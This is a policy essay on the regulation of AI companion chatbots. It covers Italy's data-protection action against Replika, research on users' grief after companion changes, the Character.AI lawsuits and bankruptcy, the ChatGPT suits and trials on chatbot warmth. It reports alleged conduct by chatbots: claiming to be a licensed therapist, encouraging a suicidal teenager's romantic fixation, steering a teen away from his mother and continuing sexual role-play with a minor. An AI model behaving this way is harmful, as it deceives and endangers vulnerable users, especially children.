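Congress had passed no comparable law when Hochul signed S9051B. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* includes one count of three federal chatbot proposals and 98 bills in 34 states. The best-known federal bill, the GUARD Act of 2025, would go further than New York by banning AI companions for minors, and would also require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. A federal law could override state rules, and President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

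## Replika in Italy: a companion app stopped under data protection law

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, usually called the Garante, ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data. This was more than three years before New York listed the features it would not allow in chatbots for minors. The Garante had no law on companions to apply, so it used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data in products of all kinds.

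### What worried the Garante and what it could act on

The case began after journalists tested Replika and reported that it had no filter for minors and gave them wholly unsuitable replies. The Garante then checked the app and found that it asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who said they were underage.

The Garante's urgent order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), described risks to minors and to emotionally vulnerable people. Luka, the American company behind Replika, advertised the app as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and find love. The Garante thought a product that affects people's moods could increase the risk to anyone "in a state of emotional fragility", as quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*.

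The Garante acted against Replika on data protection grounds, because the GDPR does not prohibit companies from encouraging lonely people to become attached to a chatbot. The regulator found that Replika's privacy policy failed to explain how Luka used personal data, especially children's, and that Luka had no clear legal basis for using that data. Luka could not rely on a contract with its younger users, because minors in Italy cannot enter into this kind of contract.

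The order took effect as soon as Luka received it, and Luka blocked the app in Italy. Adults lost access too, partly because Luka had no way to tell them from children.

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to lift the block if Luka met six conditions. Luka had to show Italian users an updated privacy policy, put an age gate on every registration page and make rejected minors wait before trying another date of birth. It also had to submit plans for keeping minors out and for letting users report inappropriate replies, and make it easy for users to see, correct or delete their data. No condition concerned emotional dependence or Replika's tendency to steer conversations towards romance, which consumer groups later observed in tests. Luka proposed a free version for Italy and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content.

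### The findings of 2025

The full decision, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), concerns Replika as it was on the day of the original order. Luka did not answer the formal charges or ask for a hearing.

Under the GDPR a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each thing it does with personal data. In Replika's privacy policy, Luka mentioned a few in general terms without linking them to particular uses, and gave none for developing the language model behind the chatbot. Luka later supplied an assessment that separated chatting from model development. But the assessment was undated, so Luka could not use it to prove that it had settled on its legal bases before February 2023.

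The policy was also available only in English. It did not specify how long Luka kept users' data, and it was likely to mislead them about transfers to the United States. It included a request that children under 13 not submit data but did not make clear that the service was for adults only.

Luka claimed the app had an age gate before the order, but the Garante found no age check at registration or afterwards. It treated this as a failure to build data protection into the product and as excessive data collection, since a service for adults does not need children's data.

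Emotional risk became legally relevant here because the GDPR requires safeguards that match the risk. The Garante concluded that children had faced a particularly high risk because the technology was new and the conversations were very sensitive. It also cited foreign press reports of self-harm associated with the chatbot. The Garante could not punish Luka for psychological harm as such, but the possibility of that harm made the missing age check a more serious breach.

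The Garante dropped a charge about children's consent, reasoning that Luka did not offer the service to minors and so had no duty to obtain such consent. This is hard to reconcile with its 2023 order, in which it noted that Replika's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission.

By April 2025 Luka had introduced age checks, but they were easy to get around. A child could register with a false date of birth, then enter her real one in her profile without losing access. Users could avoid the 24-hour wait by using private browsing and a second email address. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct these faults and the remaining ones in the privacy policy.

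On 19 May 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced a €5 million fine against Luka, the company behind Replika, and a new investigation into how Luka handles data when training its model. Replika was earning about $2 million a month from paid extras in early 2023, so the fine equalled a little under three months of that income. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, ranks it 16th among 543 Italian fines. The Garante's website lists an appeal against the decision as pending.

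### Would a narrower app have fared better?

The Garante did not block only companion apps. Eight weeks after the Replika order, it used the same emergency power against OpenAI over ChatGPT, as its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) recounts. It again objected to a missing legal basis and missing age checks. But ChatGPT is open-ended, so the case is little evidence of how the authority treats bounded tasks.

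Clearview AI is a better comparison. Its software only matches photographs of faces against billions of pictures taken from the internet. In 2022 the Garante fined the company €20 million, four times Luka's fine, for failings that included having no legal basis and poorly informing the people concerned. It also banned the company from further processing data about people in Italy. The case shows that a narrow task does not exempt a company from the GDPR. The Garante's attitude to companions cannot be inferred from the difference between the fines, because Clearview's conduct was more intrusive than Luka's, as most people in its database had never heard of it.

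The Garante would probably have responded more mildly to a harmless narrow app. If an app that identifies plants had Replika's privacy policy and no age check, the Garante could make the same findings about legal basis and transparency. But it would have little reason to block the app immediately, since a child who lied about her age would only see information about plants.

That difference fits the risk explanation. The testing explanation fits poorly, because journalists needed only a few simple conversations to expose the main problem. The Garante also did not object in principle to artificial lovers, since it was willing to let adults use them again once Luka had dealt with the privacy notice and the age checks.

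### The end of erotic role-play

At about the same time, Luka stopped Replika's companions from engaging in erotic role-play worldwide. Subscribers had been able to flirt and exchange sexual messages with them. Companions now answered such messages with "let's change the subject". Luka gave no warning, and users did not know why their companions had changed or how long the change would last. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version.

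*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) relies on press reports to describe the removal as a response to the Italian order. But the order did not mention role-play, and Luka could comply with it by blocking Italy alone. The strongest evidence of a link is a letter of 31 March 2023, in which Luka told the Garante that its response to the order included limiting sexual conversations to users who were active on 1 February. That limit applied after Luka had partly restored the feature, however, and the letter does not explain the original removal. The Garante did not require the removal, though its order may well have prompted it.

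### How users reacted

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 users wrote in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. They took 3 February as the date of the change and used language models to classify each post's emotion.

The forums had about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the change, and 141 negative and 60 positive afterwards. The shift lasted nearly a month, and the researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update. The number of posts containing phrases associated with mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The number mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

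The researchers also read a sample of 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. Users explicitly expressed sadness in 65 of them, and in 40 they linked it to the complete loss of the companion. In a similar check of 100 posts about serious mental-health effects, users explicitly described such struggles in only 34, although in 32 of those they blamed the changes to Replika. Some users did grieve, but the study cannot establish how many became ill. People who post on a Replika forum are probably not typical users, and upset users had more reason to post.

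To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Each participant imagined an update that either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and uninterested in them. Half also read that they could restore the old version. All participants then rated how much they would mourn, on a scale up to 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Old version can be restored |
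|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back reduced mourning but did not eliminate it. It also made people slightly sadder when nothing had changed, perhaps because they suspected a change. People often mispredict how they would react to an imagined event, but these predictions match what users posted when the event actually happened.

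Users could also mourn after a companion improved. In another experiment, with 302 users, mourning scores averaged 21 when the companion became better at understanding language and 40 when its new abilities let it talk to thousands of people and love hundreds of them at once.

The attachment behind these reactions can be strong. In a survey of 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit, respondents felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but not closer than they felt to a close relative. Another 120 users expected to mourn it more than they would a favourite app, brand or car, but less than a pet.

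### Other companions that changed or disappeared

Replika could have been a special case, since the change felt like a sexual rejection. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company altered, restricted or closed a companion. Safety or compliance was a reason in 15 of them. That category includes app-store rules and copyright claims as well as pressure from regulators.

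Nineteen of these events had enough Reddit posts, about 7.1 million in total, to compare the 90 days before each event with the two weeks after. The study used posts about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% when the change took effect, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%. The second estimate is less certain because its 95% interval includes the possibility of no change. Changes that cut off a way of relating to the companion were followed by larger rises in suicidal and lonely language than other changes.

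Do and colleagues measured language in forums, not suicides or diagnoses. They also included most events only if users had visibly complained, so the sample leaves out changes that nobody minded. Even so, the results suggest that Replika was not unique.

### Why withdrawal is a problem for regulators

Regulators can usually withdraw a bounded tool without this kind of harm. If a court switched off every toll camera, the operator could pay people to read number plates. Losing a narrow medical tool might be dangerous, but any replacement that worked equally well would solve the problem. Downloading another companion would not solve it for a woman who has talked to the same one for two years.

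*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026), an article about robots that people live with for years, proposes as a reason that users may care whether a changed system still seems to be the same individual. That can depend on its voice or their shared memories as well as on how well it works. The theory is untested, but it would explain why users mourned an imagined companion that had become more capable.

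Timing matters because a regulator that waits for evidence from the market may have to take a companion away from millions of people who have become attached to it, a loss it could prevent by stopping the product before launch. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions (2025)* lists the lack of a natural end to these relationships and their vulnerability to a product's closure as potentially harmful.

Users' grief is a harm caused by withdrawing a companion, to be weighed against the harm that withdrawal would prevent. It does not show that the companion was good for them or that their attachment was unhealthy, so it does not by itself justify a company's argument that users love the product too much for anyone to stop it. The Garante did not mention this harm in its 2023 order. None of these studies isolates the Italians who lost Replika altogether, so the extent of the harm in Italy is unknown.

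### What a safe withdrawal would require

Advance notice that an AI companion will shut down helps users somewhat. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning reduced people's sense of loss when an AI interaction ended, particularly among those more attached to it. The companion app Soulmate told its users about a week before it closed in 2023, which gave them time to say goodbye. Jaime Banks, who studied these users, told Scientific American that she still heard "the expression of deep grief".

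Practical help may matter more. Companies offered some in only 8 of the 30 cases, for example by letting users download their conversations or keep using an old version. Where they offered none, the immediate rise in language expressing loneliness was considerably larger. With so few cases, other differences between the companies could explain part of this gap.

Studies differ on whether users should be able to go back after a companion changes. The experiment by De Freitas and colleagues supports allowing it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed posts from five Reddit communities and found that people who believed a change was reversible could get stuck in repeated attempts to repair their companion. It recommends that companies provide a clear ending. The two findings are compatible if the company either offers a real way back or states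 that there is none, but Replika's users had neither in February 2023.

Data protection law makes it harder to preserve a companion, because that means keeping some of the most intimate data a person has ever typed, which conflicts with an order to stop processing it. The easiest compromise is to give users a copy of their data, which the GDPR already gives them a right to, though they can't talk to the copy as they did to the companion.

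A regulator could write much of this into an order. It could stop new registrations immediately and give existing adult users a few weeks to download their conversations and say goodbye. The company, rather than the companion, should explain what is happening, so that users do not experience a legal decision as a rejection. The company should also give users details of crisis services, and the companion must not send messages pleading with them to stay.

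Giving notice before a shutdown is hardest to justify for children, because a few weeks' notice would leave them exposed to the replies that caused the alarm. A regulator could limit this exposure by reducing access in stages, as Character.AI did before it closed open-ended chat to minors. If a companion is encouraging users to harm themselves, even a week's notice is too long. The Garante could not easily have given adults more time than children in 2023, because Luka did not know which of its users were adults.

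## Character.AI: deaths, lawsuits and the end of open-ended chat for minors

In November 2025 Character.AI began to stop under-18s from chatting freely with its characters. The company made this decision itself after several families sued it over their children's deaths and injuries. Replika gives each user one companion, while Character.AI hosts more than 10 million user-made characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). A teenager can talk to a fictional queen and then to a "therapist".

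### What Megan Garcia alleged

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed the first lawsuit against Character.AI over a death. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. The suit also named the company's two founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired the founders.

The most detailed ruling in the case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The defendants had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before anyone heard evidence, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and base her account of the facts on them.

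Sewell started using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked to a teacher character and to one that called itself a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of these conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a few months he had withdrawn from his family and left his basketball team, and he wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who knew nothing about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

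Sewell told this character that he felt meaningless but would keep living for her. It asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women. In their last conversation he promised to "come home" to it, and it urged him to come soon.

Those last messages, as the ruling quotes them, don't mention death. A filter that checked them one at a time would probably classify them as a love scene from a fantasy story, because they look dangerous only when read with what he had written earlier.

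In a Texas complaint from December 2024, a mother alleged that when her 17-year-old son complained about limits on his screen time, a character expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, alleged in 2025 that she had told a character about her suicidal thoughts and that it kept chatting instead of directing her to help.

### Product or speech

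Garcia argued that the app was a defective product. Under Florida law the maker of such a product can be liable even if it was careful. Character.AI replied that it provided a service, and that courts do not treat words and ideas as products.

Conway distinguished the app from what its characters expressed. Garcia could bring product liability claims over design choices, but not over the ideas in a conversation. The design choices included failing to confirm users' ages, giving users no way to exclude indecent content, and programming characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering. The distinction is hard to draw, because a character's stutter is both a design choice and part of what it says.

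The judge also let the negligence claim continue, even though the defendants did not have custody of Sewell, which is the usual reason for a duty to prevent someone's suicide. On the facts alleged, releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that they could rely on their users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to dialogue in video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in a Supreme Court case about social media, which was whether any human has made an expressive choice if a company leaves a decision to a language model.

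AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises this part of the ruling. The objection has some force, since readers can have an interest in receiving words regardless of who or what produced them. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, few people would think the lack of a human author settled the matter. Conway did not have to decide how far such protection goes, and her wording left her free to change her mind.

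Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected the ruling to encourage more lawsuits but warned that such early wins might offer "false hope". In January 2026, before the case could test that warning, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC17 News reported. The terms were not immediately available. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

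As a result, no jury decided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death. Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, though lawyers suing over other chatbots can cite it.

### From open-ended chat to Stories

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, it limited them to two hours a day. The company called the measures "more conservative than our peers" (statement quoted in Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

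The company offered minors a new format called Stories, in which they choose how the characters and plot develop (TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*). Minors could also still create characters and videos and reread their old chats. Stories gives a child much less room to confide in a character, and a tester can follow a plot more easily than a friendship. It is still not fully a bounded-task system, because a story has no correct answer.

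The decision is consistent with the testing explanation, but Character.AI also had a simpler motive. Five months earlier, Conway had allowed Garcia to sue over the app's design, so the company had reason to change that design whether or not it believed the app was harmful.

Stories was never likely to replace the open-ended chat that teenagers had lost. Chief executive Karandeep Anand acknowledged that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on features other than chat, according to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. A drop in use would be welcome if the chats were harming teenagers, but it would not show what they did instead. Apparently nobody has compared these teenagers' sleep, friendships or mental health before and after the change, or counted how many moved to another chatbot.

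It is hard to tell from the company's user numbers how the restriction on minors affected use. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2025 and told the bankruptcy court in October 2026 that it had about 12 million. Losing minors might explain part of that fall. But Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, notes that the company did not specify whether it measured the 12 million before or after the restriction, and state officials were still citing more than 20 million that same month.

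It is also unclear how many minors evaded the restriction. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described early questions about how the company would verify ages. Character.AI used a model to estimate users' ages, and adults it mistook for children could prove their age with identification. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes the age limits as easy to evade with a false birthday, but offers only anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent the company a legal notice demanding information about its protections for children. Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026.

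*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, includes accounts from users who had relied on the chatbots to cope and experienced age restrictions as the loss of that support. Several accepted limits on sexual content but wanted alternatives and time to adjust. Another user described a bot that continued a sexual role-play after learning that the user was underage. These accounts don't show how many teenagers were better off after the restrictions.

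### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would close the platform if nobody offered to keep it running.

Character.AI's accounts suggest that it would have lost money even without the lawsuits. In August 2026 it earned $5.3 million, mostly from subscriptions and advertising, but it was spending about $14 million a month and losing $8–9 million. Computing made up 45% of costs, or about $6 million, which was more than the company's entire revenue. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company called its legal costs a contributing factor in a business that was unsustainable even without them. The lawsuits also drove away investors, who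 might have covered the losses for longer.

Users averaged two hours a day on the app. Monthly advertising revenue rose fivefold in just over a year, which gave the company another reason to keep users on the app.

The chats were among the assets for sale. A year earlier, Garcia had complained to the US Senate about chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the data covered more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and included risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million in cash. It was formed in Delaware the day before Character.AI selected it, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the identity of the bidder's financial backer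 secret.

In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, particularly sensitive chats and chats that users wrote as minors. They also wanted any new owner to provide the safeguards that state laws on companion chatbots require. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes an earlier notice in which the states asked the court to address child safety and privacy in any sale.

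Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. Character.AI promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. Adults' chat histories would be transferred so that adults could continue their conversations.

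That promise meets only part of the states' objection. Someone who confided in a character at 15, in 2023, is now 18, so her account would seem to count as an adult's. The promise also wouldn't cover children who gave a false age. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. Rejecting the sale outright would keep the chats from this buyer, but unless the backup bidder stepped in, it might close the app and take away 12 million people's companions at once.

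### What a case can show

These cases contain better evidence than most reports of injury from a product, because the families had the actual conversations. After a fatal car crash, investigators have to reconstruct what the brakes did. A transcript can show that a character claimed to be a licensed therapist or kept flirting with a child, and one such transcript is enough to prove that the safeguards can fail.

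But a complaint contains the messages that a family's lawyers chose, out of what may be thousands, and the settlements ended the cases before a jury could hear both sides. A transcript also can't show what would have happened without the app. Sewell might have withdrawn from his friends because of the app, or turned to the app because he was already withdrawing, and his withdrawal and his use of the app could have made each other worse.

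*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* defines harm by comparing a person's life with two alternatives, one without the companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. The second comparison is closer to Garcia's design claims and often easier to think about. We can ask whether an app that checked ages would have let a 14-year-old have those conversations, even though we can't know whether Sewell would have lived if the app had never existed.

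### The missing denominator

To know whether an app raises the risk of suicide, we need to compare the suicide rate among its users with the rate among similar people who don't use it. Lawsuits provide neither rate, and they cover only a small, unrepresentative share of the suicides among users.

The expected number can be estimated roughly. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If Character.AI's 12 million monthly users had that rate, then

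12,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 1,080

of them would die by suicide in a year even if the app had no effect on anyone. For US minors, take the 2.1 million registered accounts and assume a rate of 6 per 100,000, which is close to the recent figure for ages 13 to 17. That gives 126 deaths a year. The true figures could easily be half or double these, because some children have several accounts or no longer use them, and people who seek out a companion may be more distressed than others of their age.

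Since users average two hours a day on the app, many users who died would have used it shortly beforehand even if it played no part in their deaths. The timing of a chat in someone's last hours is therefore weak evidence that the app contributed to the death, though the chat's content may be strong evidence. The claim that Robodebt caused 2,030 deaths rested on a similar mistake of inferring cause from timing.

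Comparing five settled lawsuits with 1,080 expected deaths does not show that the app is safe either, because parents may never find the chats, just as Sewell's therapist never learned of the app, and few bereaved families sue. If the app raised its users' risk by 20%, it would cause about 216 extra deaths a year, and the public might hear of only a handful. If it lowered the risk by 10%, it would prevent about 108 deaths a year, which court records would not show. It could also raise the risk for some users and lower it for others.

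Even a complete count of deaths might not reveal an increase. If 126 deaths are expected among US minors, the yearly total will usually fall between about 104 and 148 by chance alone, so an increase of less than about 17% could go undetected. The uncertainty about the expected number is even larger. A better study would link the company's usage records to health records, with strict privacy protection, and compare teenagers who lost open-ended chat in November 2025 with similar teenagers who had never used it. Controlled trials can measure loneliness or dependence much sooner.

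How much evidence a regulator needs depends on what it wants to do. One transcript is enough to justify stopping a character from claiming to be a licensed therapist, because nobody benefits from the lie. Banning open-ended chat for all minors also takes away something that some of them found helpful, so the rates of harm and benefit matter much more.

### The same allegations against ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot gradually became his closest confidant and advised him not to open up to his mother. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI denies causing his death. It said in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he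 had suicidal thoughts long before he used it.

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths. Three of the four people who died were adults, so a rule for minors would not have protected them. By October 2026 OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits. Florida had sued it in June, and eight other states sued on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. These allegations are not findings that ChatGPT caused a death.

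The missing denominator, the number of users, is even larger for ChatGPT. In October 2025 OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users. At the global suicide rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. OpenAI also estimated that in a given week 0.15% of its users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people, a tenth as many as used Character.AI for any purpose in a month.

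The number of lawsuits per user doesn't show whether Character.AI or ChatGPT is safer per hour of conversation. The rate is nearly thirty times as high for Character.AI, but its users are younger and spend hours a day on it, and the number of lawsuits depends on which families find a lawyer.

Raine first used ChatGPT as a homework assistant, which makes his case difficult for legislators. A law that defines companions by their design, like Oregon's, would cover Character.AI and probably miss ChatGPT. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* instead counts any system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. That definition would include Raine's ChatGPT, but OpenAI could not have known when he signed up that it would become his companion.

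Meta cut teenagers off from its AI characters worldwide until it had a revised version ready, but let them keep using its general assistant with age-appropriate protections, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. This removes the characters that most invite attachment, though a lonely teenager can still confide in the assistant.

A law could avoid some of this by basing some duties on what a chatbot does and others on the kind of product it is. Any chatbot that can receive a message about suicide needs a safe way to respond, whether its maker sells it as a friend, a tutor or a search tool. Rules against pleading with users to stay or claiming to love them can also apply to any chatbot. The law would then need the term "companion" mainly for duties that make sense only for a product built around a relationship, such as giving users notice before it closes.

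## Trials and audits: does open-ended conversation do more harm?

The lawsuits over Character.AI and ChatGPT could not show how the same teenagers would have fared without a chatbot. A randomised trial can answer that question for a group, because chance alone decides who uses which chatbot. Trials lasting a few weeks have found little or no average harm to adults' mental health. But warmer chatbots made people more attached, and regular ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI, even though most of them used it mainly for work. There is only weak evidence that open-endedness itself causes harm.

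### A trial of open, personal and impersonal conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that comes closest to testing the effects of open-ended conversation. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to discuss anything, personal topics or impersonal topics with a chatbot for four weeks. People also either typed, talked to a neutral voice or talked to an engaging voice, which made nine combinations. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

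Neither the kind of conversation nor the voice had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. An earlier version of the paper, released in March 2025, described personal topics as slightly increasing loneliness compared with open-ended conversation, but tending to reduce dependence. These small differences need caution, because comparing two kinds of conversation and two voices with a reference group on four outcomes takes 16 tests. Even if nothing had an effect, we would expect about one test (16 × 0.05 = 0.8) to look significant.

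The trial cannot rule out a small effect either. With about 327 people per kind of conversation, the difference in loneliness between two kinds has a margin of error of about 1.96 × √(2/327) ≈ 0.15 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would narrow the margin somewhat. A true effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th to the 54th percentile of loneliness, and this trial would probably not have detected it.

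The trial varied what people discussed, but all three groups used a chatbot that could talk about anything. The trial did not include a bot restricted to a set subject, like those New York exempts.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This correlation, which news coverage often treats as the trial's main finding, does not show that heavy use caused harm. The trial did not randomly assign how much people chatted, and unhappy people may chat more. To test whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to short or long daily sessions.

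### Relief after a chat, and loneliness two weeks later

De Freitas and colleagues, who also studied the Replika update, produced the best-known evidence that companions help. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a companion every day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each session. The average rating was 36.6 before a session and about 7.6 points lower afterward. But loneliness also declined gradually over the week in the control group, possibly because the researchers' daily check-ins made people feel cared for.

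According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person did, while watching YouTube helped little. A plain AI assistant helped only slightly, so much of the relief seems to come from the friendly manner that regulators distrust.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether that relief lasts. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to three groups for two weeks, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. Some chatted with "Sam", a bot designed to act like a caring friend. Others texted a first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

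Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. But only those who had texted another student were less lonely at the end, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Those students were also the most likely to keep up the routine afterwards. These results do not contradict those of De Freitas and colleagues, who measured loneliness within minutes of a chat, because a companion can make people feel better every evening without changing how lonely they are two weeks later.

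*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the trial that comes closest to comparing a companion with a bounded task. For three weeks, 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games. The companion had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

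That result is weak evidence against the view that companions are addictive and narrow software isn't, because with about 90 people in each group the margin of error is about 0.3 standard deviations. A strong habit is also different from emotional dependence, since people can play word games every day without avoiding their friends.

A longer study in China had a more encouraging result for companions. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that college students with severe loneliness who talked to Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months. These students had more room to improve than the average participant in the other trials. Their results may not apply to people who already have friends, but companions are meant to help lonely people.

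### One model at five levels of warmth

The largest of these trials, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), tested a design feature that regulators want to limit. The researchers, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied how much one language model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user.

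As a language model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers, *v*, that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added a multiple of it to the model's internal state *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

At λ = 1 the model joked, simulated emotions, confided in the user and claimed to have had personal experiences. At λ = 0 it behaved as usual, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Setting λ gives finer control than a written instruction such as "be friendly", and users cannot change the setting through conversation.

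For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The version, the topic (their emotional lives or UK politics), and whether the model could use their earlier conversations were all assigned at random. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and returned a month later.

The warm versions (λ above 0) made people more attached than the cold ones did. On scales of 0 to 100, their users scored 10.3 points higher on feeling understood, 6.0 points higher on sadness when conversations ended, and slightly higher, by 2.7 points, on reliance on the model. Discussing emotions had a larger effect on reliance. People who did so scored 8.6 points higher than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the last.

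People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at parting rose over the same period. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern seen in addiction, in which a person wants something more while liking it less.

Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower for the warmest version, so a regulator who banned only the most effusive behaviour would still allow the version that people become most attached to. The median language model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that version, behaving like λ ≈ 0.3.

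Over a month, warmth had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety and general well-being taken together. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small average effect. Warmth had no detectable effect on loneliness or social connection either.

People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than people who had talked to the model only once, so the researchers suspect that they missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed. The comparison with people who talked to the model once is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

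The memory result is relevant to the memory limits in the EU KIDS Act proposal and New York's law. People noticed when the model had access to their history, but this had little effect on their attachment. This is some evidence that memory limits alone would not help much. However, the participants were adults who chatted for a few minutes a day for a month, and a year of shared history may affect a 14-year-old differently.

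### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of taking chatbots away. The participants were 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI. Half had to stop for two weeks and the other half for one day. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants during the ban.

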